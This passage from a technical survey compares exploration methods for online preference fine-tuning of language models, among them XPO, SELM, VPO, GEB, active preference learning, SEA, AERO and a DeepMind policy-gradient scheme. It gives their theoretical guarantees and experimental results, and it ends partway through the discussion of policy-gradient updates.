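Thompson sampling and infomax both need an ensemble of reward predictors. A developer who trains only a policy can instead explore by adding a term to the direct loss to move the policy towards responses nobody has compared yet, or by sampling pairs as usual and using the policy's implicit reward to choose which ones to label.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* why sampling from the current policy may not be enough. Their example has two responses, and the reference policy almost never produces the better one. Online DPO learns nothing about a response it hasn't sampled. For β below about 0.09, they prove that, with a fixed probability, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the penalised objective for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is only six comparisons at β = 0.05, but about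 134,000 at β = 0.01. Fresh samples don't help here because nothing in online DPO's objective encourages the policy to try the better response.

### Optimism as one extra term

The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The system acts on whichever reward function would let it do best, among those that fit the data about equally well. If that reward function is right, the system has found a good response; otherwise, the next comparisons lower its estimate of that response's reward.

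To build this into training, let J(r) be the highest value the penalised objective can reach under a reward function r. An optimistic learner minimises the usual reward-model loss minus α · J(r), where α sets the strength of the optimism. But adding 10 points to every reward raises J(r) by 10 without changing any predicted comparison. Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, remove this loophole by requiring rewards to average zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. The rest follows from the link between rewards and policies that gave DPO:

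1. For a single prompt, J(r) equals β log Z, so r(y) = β log(π_r(y) / π_ref(y)) + J(r), where π_r is the best policy for r.
2. Averaging both sides over π_cal makes the left side zero.
3. Therefore J(r) = −β · E_cal[log π_r(y) − log π_ref(y)].

The reference policy never changes, so a high J(r) means a low average log-probability for the calibration policy's responses. The method from Xie and colleagues, XPO, uses the reference policy for calibration. Its loss is

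L_XPO = −Σ log σ(βρ) + α Σ log π_θ(ỹ | x)

In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. An annotator compares them, and the policy then trains on all the pairs collected so far. Since training minimises the loss, the second sum lowers the probability of every reference response ỹ, whether it won or lost, and shifts that probability to other responses. Xie and colleagues describe this as a one-line change to online DPO.

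Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C 1%, and β is 1. Annotators have compared only A with B and split evenly. As long as A and B are equally likely, the DPO loss does not depend on the probability of C. If C's reward could be up to 5 points above or below theirs, the policies that fit the labels give C anywhere from 0.007% to 60%. J(r) is 0.04 at the low end, 0 at the reference policy and 0.86 at the high end, so the optimistic choice is the policy that produces C 60% of the time. About 60% of the next pairs then compare C with A or B, compared with 2% if both responses came from the reference policy.

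Gradient descent may not find that solution. The extra term has an average gradient of zero when the policy equals the reference, and if the probability of C drifts slightly below 1%, the term pushes it down further. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is non-convex, so training can get stuck, and they expect the problem to get harder as β falls.

### The guarantee for XPO

After T comparisons, the best policy that XPO has produced falls short of the optimum by at most an amount of order

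(V_max + R_max) · e^(2·R_max) · √(C_cov · log|Π| / T)

if one ignores smaller logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest possible reward, V_max limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The coverability, C_cov, measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover every policy. With two responses it is at most 2, because a dataset containing each response half the time covers any policy to within a factor of 2. Guarantees for passive methods depend instead on how well the reference policy covers the others. If it produces the better response once in a million samples, that factor can reach a million.

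The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the best policy, and that every round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which gradient descent can't guarantee in practice because the loss is non-convex. The factor of e^(2·R_max) is also large, at about 22,000 for rewards of up to 5 points. Xie and colleagues note that all earlier guarantees for this setting also depend exponentially on the reward range. The theorem's main contribution is to remove the exponential dependence on 1/β that makes passive sampling slow in their two-response example.

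The proof depends on how the response pairs are sampled. If both responses come from the current policy, the method can fail to explore at low β even when the reference policy has good coverage. The second response can instead come from any fixed policy or from a mixture of all the policies so far.

### SELM and VPO

Two other groups published similar losses in the same month. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, introduced SELM, and Mei and colleagues called their method VPO. The main differences lie in the pairs and the reference policy:

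| Method | Responses compared | Responses pushed down | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference | The reference responses | Fixed |
| SELM | Best and worst of one new response and two from a dataset | The new responses | Replaced after each round |
| VPO | Two from the current policy | Samples from a chosen calibration policy | Fixed |

Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM explores more selectively than DPO, because its extra term reduces the probability of responses with low implicit rewards. Their theorem only weakly supports this claim. It concerns the policy that minimises the implicit reward while staying close to the current policy. That policy is always the reference policy, even if the implicit rewards are wrong.

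For a fixed dataset, Mei and colleagues also reverse the sign of their term, so that training raises the probability of the calibration responses and becomes more cautious. If those are the preferred responses in the dataset, the result is close to DPO with an added supervised term. For online training, they prove that cumulative regret grows in proportion to √T when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. But the bound includes a factor of exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the weights, and this factor is about 163,000 when C = 1 and β = 0.1. In simulated bandit problems with 10 and 50 options, a well-chosen α reduced long-run regret compared with no bonus, but slightly increased regret in the first 100 rounds.

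Xie et al. and Zhang et al. each compared their method with iterative DPO on language models, running three rounds with a learned preference model as the annotator. The table gives the final scores. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Method | Starting model | Benchmark | Iterative DPO | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
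| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| XPO | Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2 | 34.7 |

The gains are all in the same direction but small. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on these benchmarks can vary by three or four points between random seeds, and XPO was slightly behind DPO after the first round. The SELM scores are somewhat more reliable because they are averages over three runs. SELM's results also depended on α. A very small value gave nearly the same results as iterative DPO, and a large one made the policy too optimistic to be effective.

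XPO does seem sample-efficient. An existing model trained from the same starting point used eight generated responses per prompt, four times as many as XPO, and learned from the best and worst of them. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard, ahead of XPO on one benchmark and behind on the other.

### Whether the bonus encourages exploration

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that the theory behind these methods doesn't produce optimism. The paper defines a bonus as optimistic if it raises a response's probability more strongly when earlier policies sampled that response less often. It uses the reference policy as a proxy for those earlier policies.

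They apply this test to J(r) itself. Under the usual KL penalty, a learner can increase J(r) without limit by adding a constant to every reward, so the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Some other penalties are worse. If the KL divergence is averaged over the reference policy's responses instead of the current policy's, the bonus rewards a high average log-probability for the reference responses, which pulls the policy back towards the reference. This is the XPO term with the opposite sign.

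The objection is weaker against the published algorithms. VPO fixes the average reward, and SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference policy's responses, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't improve either objective. Li and colleagues agree that all three losses, as implemented, satisfy their condition, but point out that the derivations don't extend to other penalties.

Their fix, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), lets the reward inside the bonus also depend on the reference probability, in a way that cancels the pull towards the reference. This gives a family of bonuses. In the simplest, training lowers an increasing function of the policy's probability, averaged over reference responses. XPO and SELM use the logarithm, and one GEB variant uses the probability itself. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to the rejected response in each pair, so that it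 doesn't lower the probability of preferred responses.

They compared the methods over three rounds with a reward model as the annotator. The table gives win rates against the starting model under the usual KL penalty:

| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three variants | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

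GEB beat plain iterative DPO on both models by one to three points, which none of the three earlier methods clearly did. Li and colleagues also found that GEB policies sampled more responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. The text was hardly more varied, however, as the share of distinct two-word sequences was 27.0% for DPO and between 26.9% and 27.4% for the GEB variants.

The benefit was larger on problems chosen to need exploration. Li and colleagues took a set of mathematics problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, which left about 12,000. A program checked the answers. After training, they gave each model 16 attempts at every test problem. DPO solved 57.8% of the problems in OlympiadBench, and the GEB variants solved 64.6% to 65.8%. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, DPO solved 23.2% and the GEB variants solved 28.2%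 to 29.5%. The experiment didn't include XPO, SELM or VPO, so the advantage may come from having any working bonus rather than GEB's in particular. The result does fit the theory that exploration helps most when the reference policy rarely produces good answers.

### Comparisons that leave the wrong question open

A policy that tries new responses can still waste labels if it compares them with the wrong alternatives. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) constructs an example for each of the two ways of forming pairs.

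Suppose A has a reward of 1, and B and C have rewards of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and VPO's calibration policy produces A more than half the time. If the first pair is B and C, the comparison gives no information about A. The most optimistic reward function then gives A the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest. The next policy almost never samples A, so annotators keep comparing B with C and learn nothing about A. With probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the best policy for ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. If r_max/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

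Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy, as XPO does, avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose the reference policy almost always answers A, which has a reward of 0, while B has a reward of 10 and C a reward of 8. Nearly every pair compares B or C with A, and A nearly always loses. The labels show that B and C are both good, but not that B is better than C, although annotators comparing the two directly would choose B 88% of the time. Li and Yan prove a weaker result for this case. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the optimum for a number of rounds that grows as B and C become rarer under the reference. They place SELM in the same group, but the version that Zhang and colleagues ran replaces its reference after each round and uses responses from a dataset, so the example doesn't describe it exactly.

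Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updating the calibration policy every round. As the policies improve, annotators compare increasingly good responses with each other. The cumulative regret is then of order

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

times factors that grow only polynomially with the size of the rewards and the number of responses. The exponent is 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, so regret grows faster with T than the √T in earlier bounds, but without the exponential factors. The bound also increases with the mismatch between the reference policy and people's preferences.

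The result covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses. A bound polynomial in the number of responses is still enormous for a language model, and Li and Yan report no experiments. Their examples are more useful in practice than the bound because they show that a developer should check which pairs an optimistic method collects as well as which responses it produces. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends exploration bonuses to a related problem in which the policy must also keep an expected cost below a limit.

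### Choosing pairs by implicit reward

Active preference learning (APL) leaves the DPO loss alone and changes which pairs annotators see. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, repeat the following steps:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Rank the pairs by the absolute difference between their implicit rewards.
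3. Have an annotator label the 128 pairs with the largest differences.
4. Retrain the starting model with DPO on all the labels so far.

The rule selects the pairs about which the policy is most certain, rather than those with predictions close to 50%. Muldrew and colleagues reason that a confident mistake produces a large DPO update. With an implicit reward difference of 2, the weight on the update is proportional to 0.88 if the policy is wrong and 0.12 if it is right. With no difference, it is proportional to 0.5 either way. Confident pairs therefore get larger weights on average only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them.

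An optional first step keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the policy's responses are most spread out. The experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to complete film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rates are averages over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and human-written summaries for Reddit:

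| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Largest implicit difference | With the entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

The rule has no clear advantage in the first batch because the policy still equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the ranking is meaningless. In later batches, it saves a moderate number of labels. On reviews, it did nearly as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768. To save these labels, the system generates 16 to 31 times as many pairs as it labels and retrains from scratch after every batch.

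Muldrew and colleagues found that the selected pairs included many confident mistakes, as they had hoped. The wider gaps may also have helped because pairs with large differences in implicit reward tend to contain one good response and one poor one, if those rewards are even roughly accurate. Such pairs trained better DPO policies in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. The APL results don't separate the two explanations.

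### One network for policy and reward

None of these methods has a direct measure of uncertainty about the reward, because a policy gives each response only one implicit reward. In the example with a rare response C, a policy that still equals the reference gives A, B and C implicit rewards of zero. For A and B, this could reflect 1,000 evenly split labels, whereas for C it reflects no labels. The policy's probabilities would be the same with or without the 1,000 labels. In an ensemble reward model, the heads' estimates would match for A and B but could differ for C.

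A policy's entropy doesn't measure uncertainty about which responses are better. A policy can spread its probability over many responses because they are equally good, or concentrate it on one that nobody has compared with the alternatives.

An optimistic loss avoids the problem by adding a term that pushes the policy away from familiar responses. The DPO loss counteracts this term only where there are comparisons. This works best if the loss includes all earlier comparisons, as it does in XPO. SELM trains each round on a new third of its dataset, so earlier labels affect training only through what the network has retained.

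A developer can add an uncertainty estimate, but this requires extra components. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes AE-DPO, which uses a confidence interval around the reward to select data but lacks the theoretical guarantees of the paper's main method. A developer can also train several policies and measure their disagreement, but each policy then has to be a language model or an adapter. PEPO does something similar with fixed data. Muldrew and colleagues leave explicit modelling of this uncertainty to future work.

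Sharing one network also means that an optimistic method can explore a response only by making the policy produce it. In the earlier example, the policy gives answer C 60% of the time before anyone has judged it. Paid annotators can mark C as worse, but live users would receive many bad answers if C is poor. A separate reward model can pick C for a comparison without changing the policy, provided C appears among the candidates.

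## The SEA algorithm: reward learning, exploration and a direct loss together

SEA combines an ensemble of reward predictors, active selection of the pairs that annotators compare, and a direct loss. Liu and colleagues presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, along with software for running it.

### One round of training

The policy starts as a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model, which also serves as the fixed reference. The ensemble starts with random weights and no labels. Each round has six steps:

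1. Draw a prompt and sample 20 responses from the current policy.
2. Pick one ensemble member at random. The response it scores highest is the first of the pair.
3. Choose the second response: the most uncertain partner for the first with paid annotators, or another member's favourite with live users.
4. With probability γ, send the pair to an annotator and store the label. Otherwise, have a randomly chosen ensemble member label it.
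5. Train the ensemble on the stored labels.
6. Train the policy on the new pair with DPO, IPO, SLiC or another direct loss.

In practice, the system handles 128 prompts at a time. It uses real labels only for the first 1,000 samples and then sets γ to 0.7, so annotators label about 90 of the 128 pairs in each later batch and the ensemble labels the other 38. On this schedule, 50,000 prompts need about 35,300 real labels.

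The policy trains on each pair only in the round that produced it, while the ensemble trains on five batches drawn at random from all the real labels so far and can learn from the same label several times. This difference makes sense given the shuffling experiments by Tang and colleagues, in which a policy learned less from responses it was no longer producing. A reward model only has to score responses, so old comparisons can still be useful to it.

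The ensemble's own labels never enter the stored set. If they did, its members would train on their own predictions and could become more confident without new evidence.

The policy determines how well 20 samples represent all possible responses. A response that the policy produces 1% of the time has an 18% chance of being among the 20 candidates. If training raises its probability to 5%, that chance rises to 64%.

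### The ensemble and a misprinted sign

The ensemble consists of 20 small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on top of a frozen 0.4-billion-parameter language model. In most of the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter reward model serves as the annotator. Liu and colleagues chose a much smaller model for the ensemble because people's preferences may be more complex than anything the system can represent.

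Each member has its own copy of the usual reward-model loss, plus a term that depends on how far its weights φ_k have moved from their random starting values φ_k⁰. The 2024 paper prints the total as

Σ_k (L(φ_k) − λ · ‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖)

and describes the second term as regularisation towards the starting weights. With a minus sign it would do the opposite. Where the labels say nothing about a weight, the loss would keep falling as the weight moved away from its starting value, without limit.

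The sign is probably a misprint. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, built a later algorithm on SEA and adapted parts of their reward-modelling code from its software. Their version of the loss is

Σ_k (L(φ_k) + λ · ‖φ_k − φ_k⁰‖²)

with λ at 0.5, the value that Liu and colleagues also used. The plus sign keeps each member near its own starting point, as intended. This version also squares the distance, so the pull gets stronger as a weight moves further away.

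### Why the policy learns from the ensemble's labels

In SEA, the policy is both the final model and the source of the candidates from which the ensemble picks. Liu and colleagues argue that training only on annotators' labels would suit the final model but could make the policy a worse source of candidates, because it would move towards responses that annotators had already favoured. It might then rarely produce responses that one ensemble member scores highly and the others don't, so the system could not send them to annotators. Labels from individual members are meant to keep such responses among the candidates.

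The full policy loss is a weighted average of the two sources, where F is the direct loss:

γ · E_real[F] + (1 − γ) · E_ensemble[F]

This probably gives any one member's unusual opinions little influence on the policy. With 20 members and γ at 0.7, each member labels about two pairs in a batch of 128, and the other members' labels largely offset its influence. If two-thirds of the members score response A above response C, random labelling over many draws trains the policy as if it had a soft label of 0.67 for A, and at β = 0.1 the DPO loss is then lowest at a gap of 6.9. So the policy mostly learns what the ensemble prefers on balance, with weaker updates where the members disagree.

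The ensemble's labels may help simply because they give the policy about 43% more pairs to train on for each real label, without taking more of annotators' time. They also extend what the ensemble has learned from old comparisons to the policy's newest responses.

Singhal and colleagues compared two ways of making these labels in their algorithm, which uses the ensemble only for prompts on which its members' predictions mostly agree. Labels from the average prediction worked slightly better than labels from randomly chosen members, with the difference appearing about halfway through training. Preserving the differences between members' predictions brought no benefit, at least on these prompts.

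### The likeness to Dyna

SEA resembles Dyna, a reinforcement-learning design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. A Dyna system learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then trains its policy on both real and predicted experience, so it needs fewer real trials. In SEA, the annotator is the environment and the reward ensemble is the learned model. The ensemble only has to predict which response the annotator will prefer, because a language model's episode ends with the response, whereas a robot's model also has to predict the next situation after each action.

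In Dyna's terms, the reward model is the learned model. Two-stage RLHF trains the policy entirely on the reward model's predictions, while a direct loss on human labels uses no learned model. A system that samples several answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest is using that model to plan.

SEA also has Dyna's weaknesses. A model trained continually on changing data can forget what it learned earlier, and Liu and colleagues leave this to future work. Drawing training batches from all past labels probably limits the forgetting. Errors in the model also reach the policy, and the published pseudocode does little to prevent this, because it selects each pair before deciding whether an annotator or the ensemble will label it. Under the selection rule for paid annotators, the ensemble therefore labels pairs on which its own members disagree most.

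### Software for continuous training

The theory of exploration usually assumes many rounds of comparison, but most earlier experiments with language models had only a few large rounds. Updating the policy after every batch is slow because generating and labelling responses takes longer than training on them. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote oat, a program in which actor processes generate responses, an oracle service labels them, and a learner process updates the policy and sends the new weights to every actor after each step. On the same eight GPUs, oat completed each batch up to 2.5 times as fast as Hugging Face's implementation of online DPO, with the largest speedup at 2.8 billion parameters.

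Researchers can run SEA, XPO and APL in the same program, which removes some of the incidental differences between separate codebases. The 2025 entries in the update list on PyPI's *OAT* page all concern reinforcement learning, which is a change of direction. The first, from January, adds support for mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Each method had 50,000 training prompts and a budget of 50,000 queries. Liu and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds. They compared SEA with offline and passive online training for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. For DPO, they also tested XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to the loss, and APL, which selects pairs by implicit reward. They left out SELM because it is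 very similar to XPO.

Online training beat offline training in every combination of model size and loss, and SEA beat both. With DPO, SEA needed between a fifth and half as many queries as passive online training to reach the same win rate.

The other two exploration methods became less useful as the models grew:

| Method | 1B | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Slightly better final win rate than passive online DPO | No improvement over passive online DPO |
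| APL | Large saving in queries | Saving shrinks, and almost disappears at 6.9B |
| SEA | Clear improvement | Clear improvement |

XPO and APL may have been at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, where training ran in a few large rounds. The best settings for continuous updates could be different. Still, the APL result agrees with a later finding by Oh and colleagues, who selected pairs with a version of APL and saw little gain over random pairs, even when models from the GPT-5 family labelled the pairs for Qwen2.5-7B.

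The results also depended on the direct loss. At 1 billion parameters, offline training with DPO, IPO or SLiC reached a win rate of around 70% against the starting model. Online training then helped SLiC a little less than DPO or IPO, and adding SEA's exploration helped DPO far more than the other two. SEA can run with any direct loss, but the savings measured with DPO may not apply to the others. The researchers also tuned the losses unequally, searching over β for IPO but using only one value each for DPO (0.1) and SLiC (0.2).

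The SEA experiments used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B both to label the training pairs and to judge the results, so the win rates are weaker evidence of how good the summaries were. The BPO experiments also used one reward model for both tasks.

### What each component contributes

To find out where the gains came from, Liu and colleagues trained seven variants at 1 billion parameters with DPO. Some answer test prompts with the policy alone, while others sample several answers and return the one the ensemble scores highest (best-of-N sampling).

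| Variant | Pairs for comparison | What trains | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, passive online DPO | Two policy samples | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | Chosen by the ensemble | Policy and ensemble, real labels only | Policy |
| 3, SEA | Chosen by the ensemble | Policy and ensemble, policy on mixed labels | Policy |
| 4 | Two policy samples | Policy and ensemble, real labels only | Best-of-N |
| 5 | Chosen by the ensemble | Policy and ensemble, real labels only | Best-of-N |
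| 6 | Chosen by the ensemble | Policy and ensemble, policy on mixed labels | Best-of-N |
| 7 | Chosen by the ensemble | Ensemble only | Best-of-N from the starting model |

Performance improved from variant 1 to 2 to 3, and likewise from 4 to 5 to 6. Choosing pairs with the ensemble and mixing in its labels therefore each helped, whichever way the system produced its test answers.

Variant 7 is the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues, which stopped improving once its ensemble converged. It matches variant 5 except that its policy stays fixed, so comparing the two isolates the effect of policy learning.

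The step from variant 1 to variant 2 is harder to interpret. Variant 1 compares two ordinary samples, whereas variant 2 generates 20 and includes the one that an ensemble member scores highest. The pairs in variant 2 should contain better responses even if the ensemble's uncertainty is uninformative. A variant that chose from the same 20 candidates by their average scores would separate the benefit of selecting high-scoring responses from the benefit of using uncertainty, but the ablation doesn't include one. Dwaracherla and colleagues found a large advantage for using an uncertainty estimate, though only with a fixed policy.

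The benefit of mixed labels is also hard to isolate. At an equal number of queries, variant 3 has trained its policy on more pairs than variant 2, and this extra training could explain some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to better candidates.

No variant combines passive pairs with mixed labels, either, so the experiments don't measure how much a separate reward model helps the policy when that model plays no part in choosing comparisons. Swamy and colleagues found such a benefit on the same summarisation task, using a full-sized reward model and no active exploration. A similar benefit may account for some of SEA's total gain.

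### Selection rules for users and annotators

Another experiment changed only how SEA selected pairs. To measure quality for live users, the researchers averaged the win rate of the responses that the system showed during training. For paid annotators, they regularly tested the latest policy on prompts it hadn't trained on.

| Selection rule | Responses shown during training | Latest policy on new prompts |
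|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Best | Worst |
| Thompson sampling, then the most uncertain partner | Middle | Best |
| Infomax | Worst | Middle |

The results fit the theory that the two settings need different rules. Double Thompson sampling gave users good answers, but the system learned less from the comparisons. Liu and colleagues add that the two responses it picks tend to be similarly good, which makes the updates from a direct loss smaller.

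Infomax did better here than in the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues or the comparison by Melikidze and colleagues. The candidates in that comparison came from 30 different models, so a rule that ignored quality could easily pick two poor responses. SEA draws all its candidates from one improving policy, so that mistake does less harm. This may explain the difference, although the studies also used different tasks and training schedules.

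### A less predictable annotator

Unlike people, the Skywork model always gives the same label to the same pair. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison at 1 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator. Win rates fluctuated more during training, and the order of the other exploration methods changed. APL learned quickly at first but finished behind passive online DPO. XPO overtook passive online DPO after an unstable start. SEA still learned fastest and finished with the highest win rate.

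SEA's advantage therefore doesn't depend on one reward model's preferences, but the rankings of APL and XPO apparently do. GPT-4o-mini is still a single model with fairly consistent preferences, unlike a group of human annotators.

### Tests on newer models

Singhal and colleagues ran SEA again in November 2026, as a baseline for AERO. They used general instructions from UltraFeedback in place of Reddit posts, and started from models that already followed instructions well. The Skywork model again supplied the labels, but a version of GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates at the end of training, with the number of queries in brackets:

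| Model | Before training | Passive online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

SEA did better than passive online DPO on all three models with fewer queries. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 40.6% after 9,300 queries, about a quarter of what passive DPO needed for a similar score. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it passed passive DPO's final score with fewer than half as many queries. Both figures are consistent with the original claim of a two- to fivefold saving, and this time the judge was independent of the annotator. The figures are rough because the intermediate scores and all the 8B results come from single runs.

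SEA's gain of nearly 15 points on AlpacaEval 2 did not extend to the harder requests in Arena-Hard. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a correction for length and formatting, the Llama-3-8B model scored 17.0% before training, 17.7% after passive online DPO and 15.8% after SEA. The margins of error overlap, so SEA may not have made the model worse.

### Which pairs need a real label

SEA decides at random whether an annotator or the ensemble labels a pair. AERO makes this decision according to how much the ensemble disagrees about the prompt. Each of the 20 members votes for its favourite among 20 candidate responses, and the system calculates the entropy of the votes:

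VE = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of votes for response j. The score is 0 if all the members agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two responses, and 3.0 if each votes for a different one. The median was 0.41 in a test run, about what a split of 17 votes to 3 would give.

AERO sends prompts with high scores to the annotator and has the ensemble label the rest, using a standard statistical method to set the cutoff score for each batch. It selects pairs for the annotator much as SEA does. For the ensemble, it selects the pair with the most confident average prediction. It also discards pairs that the members individually predict to be close to a tie.

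Singhal and colleagues tested whether the disagreement score mattered by replacing it with random assignment at the same average ratio. AERO had a higher average win rate than this random version at every query budget they compared, so SEA's random choice probably wastes some labels.

A further test suggests that SEA's 70% share of real labels is also higher than necessary. Sending the annotator only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement took 10,400 queries and gave a 66.2% win rate against the starting model, compared with about 27,000 queries and roughly 64% under AERO's usual rule. The policy in the 15% run learned mostly from ensemble labels, apparently with no loss in performance. But this was a single-seed run, and the annotator model was also the judge.

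These labels were useful even though many were wrong. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the ensemble's labels against the annotator, and 76.4% matched. The annotator is deterministic, so random noise in its answers can't explain the mismatches. AERO had also picked prompts on which the members largely agreed and pairs on which they were confident. Most members must therefore have shared many of the errors, as Afrin and Shihab's analysis of ensembles predicts. SEA's own ensemble labels may be even less accurate, since SEA doesn't use them only for easy cases.

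### What the saved labels cost

SEA saves annotators' time by using more computation. In the three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, it generated 3.84 million responses, ten times as many as passive online DPO. It used about 170 GPU-hours and 135,900 queries, compared with 67 GPU-hours and 192,000 queries for passive DPO over the same number of training steps. The 20 ensemble members add little computation because they share one encoding of each response from the frozen model.

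Using more computation to save labels is very favourable if people supply the labels. SEA used roughly 100 extra GPU-hours to save 56,100 labels, which would have taken about 4,700 hours of work at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed. The trade is much less attractive if a reward model supplies the labels, as in nearly all of these experiments, because another query then takes a fraction of a second of computation.

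## Exploration with a policy gradient in place of the direct loss

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that learns rewards separately and uses them to explore. Like SEA, it has an ensemble reward model and chooses which responses to compare, but it updates the policy with a policy gradient instead of a direct loss. Some of the same researchers ran the 2024 Gemini Nano experiments, in which the policy never changed.

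### Four training schemes

The researchers compared four schemes. All of them learn a reward model from the labels and train the policy against it.

| Scheme | Source of the compared responses | Choice of pair | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | Both models retrained from their starting weights each period |
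| Online RLHF | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Both models, after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain two of 16 | Both models, after every 64 labels |

"Offline" here describes only the labels. The policy still trains on responses that it has just sampled and the reward model has scored, so the baseline is ordinary two-stage training rather than DPO on a fixed dataset.

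Every run started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The researchers used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation, on subjects from creative writing to coding and science. In place of human annotators, they used a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. They sampled each label from the reward model's Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy. They also used the reward model to calculate the win rate, which is the average probability it gave to the trained model's response beating the starting model's.

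### The policy update

The update is a form of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. REINFORCE samples a response and moves the policy along the gradient of that response's log-probability, multiplied by a signal of how good the response was. In the DeepMind system, the signal comes from the reward model's predicted probability p that response y beats another response y′:

(p − ½) · ∇log π_θ(y | x) − β · ∇KL

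The KL penalty compares the policy with an anchor whose weights are a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. It covers the full next-token distribution at each position in the response, so it also penalizes shifts of probability towards tokens that neither response contains.

Asghari and colleagues apply the update to every pair in both orders. Reversing the order turns p into 1 − p, which flips the sign of the signal. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two updates add up to

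(p − ½) · (∇log π_θ(y | x) − ∇log π_θ(y′ | x))

The expression in the second bracket is the gradient of the gap ρ between the two log-ratios, with y first, because the reference policy's probabilities never change. DPO, IPO and SLiC also change the policy only along this gradient. They differ from the policy gradient in the number that multiplies it. With p as a soft label and constant factors left out, the multipliers at p = 0.9 and β = 0.1 are:

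| Update | Multiplier | ρ = 0 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | p − σ(βρ) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| IPO | p − ½ − βρ | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Policy gradient without its KL penalty | p − ½ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

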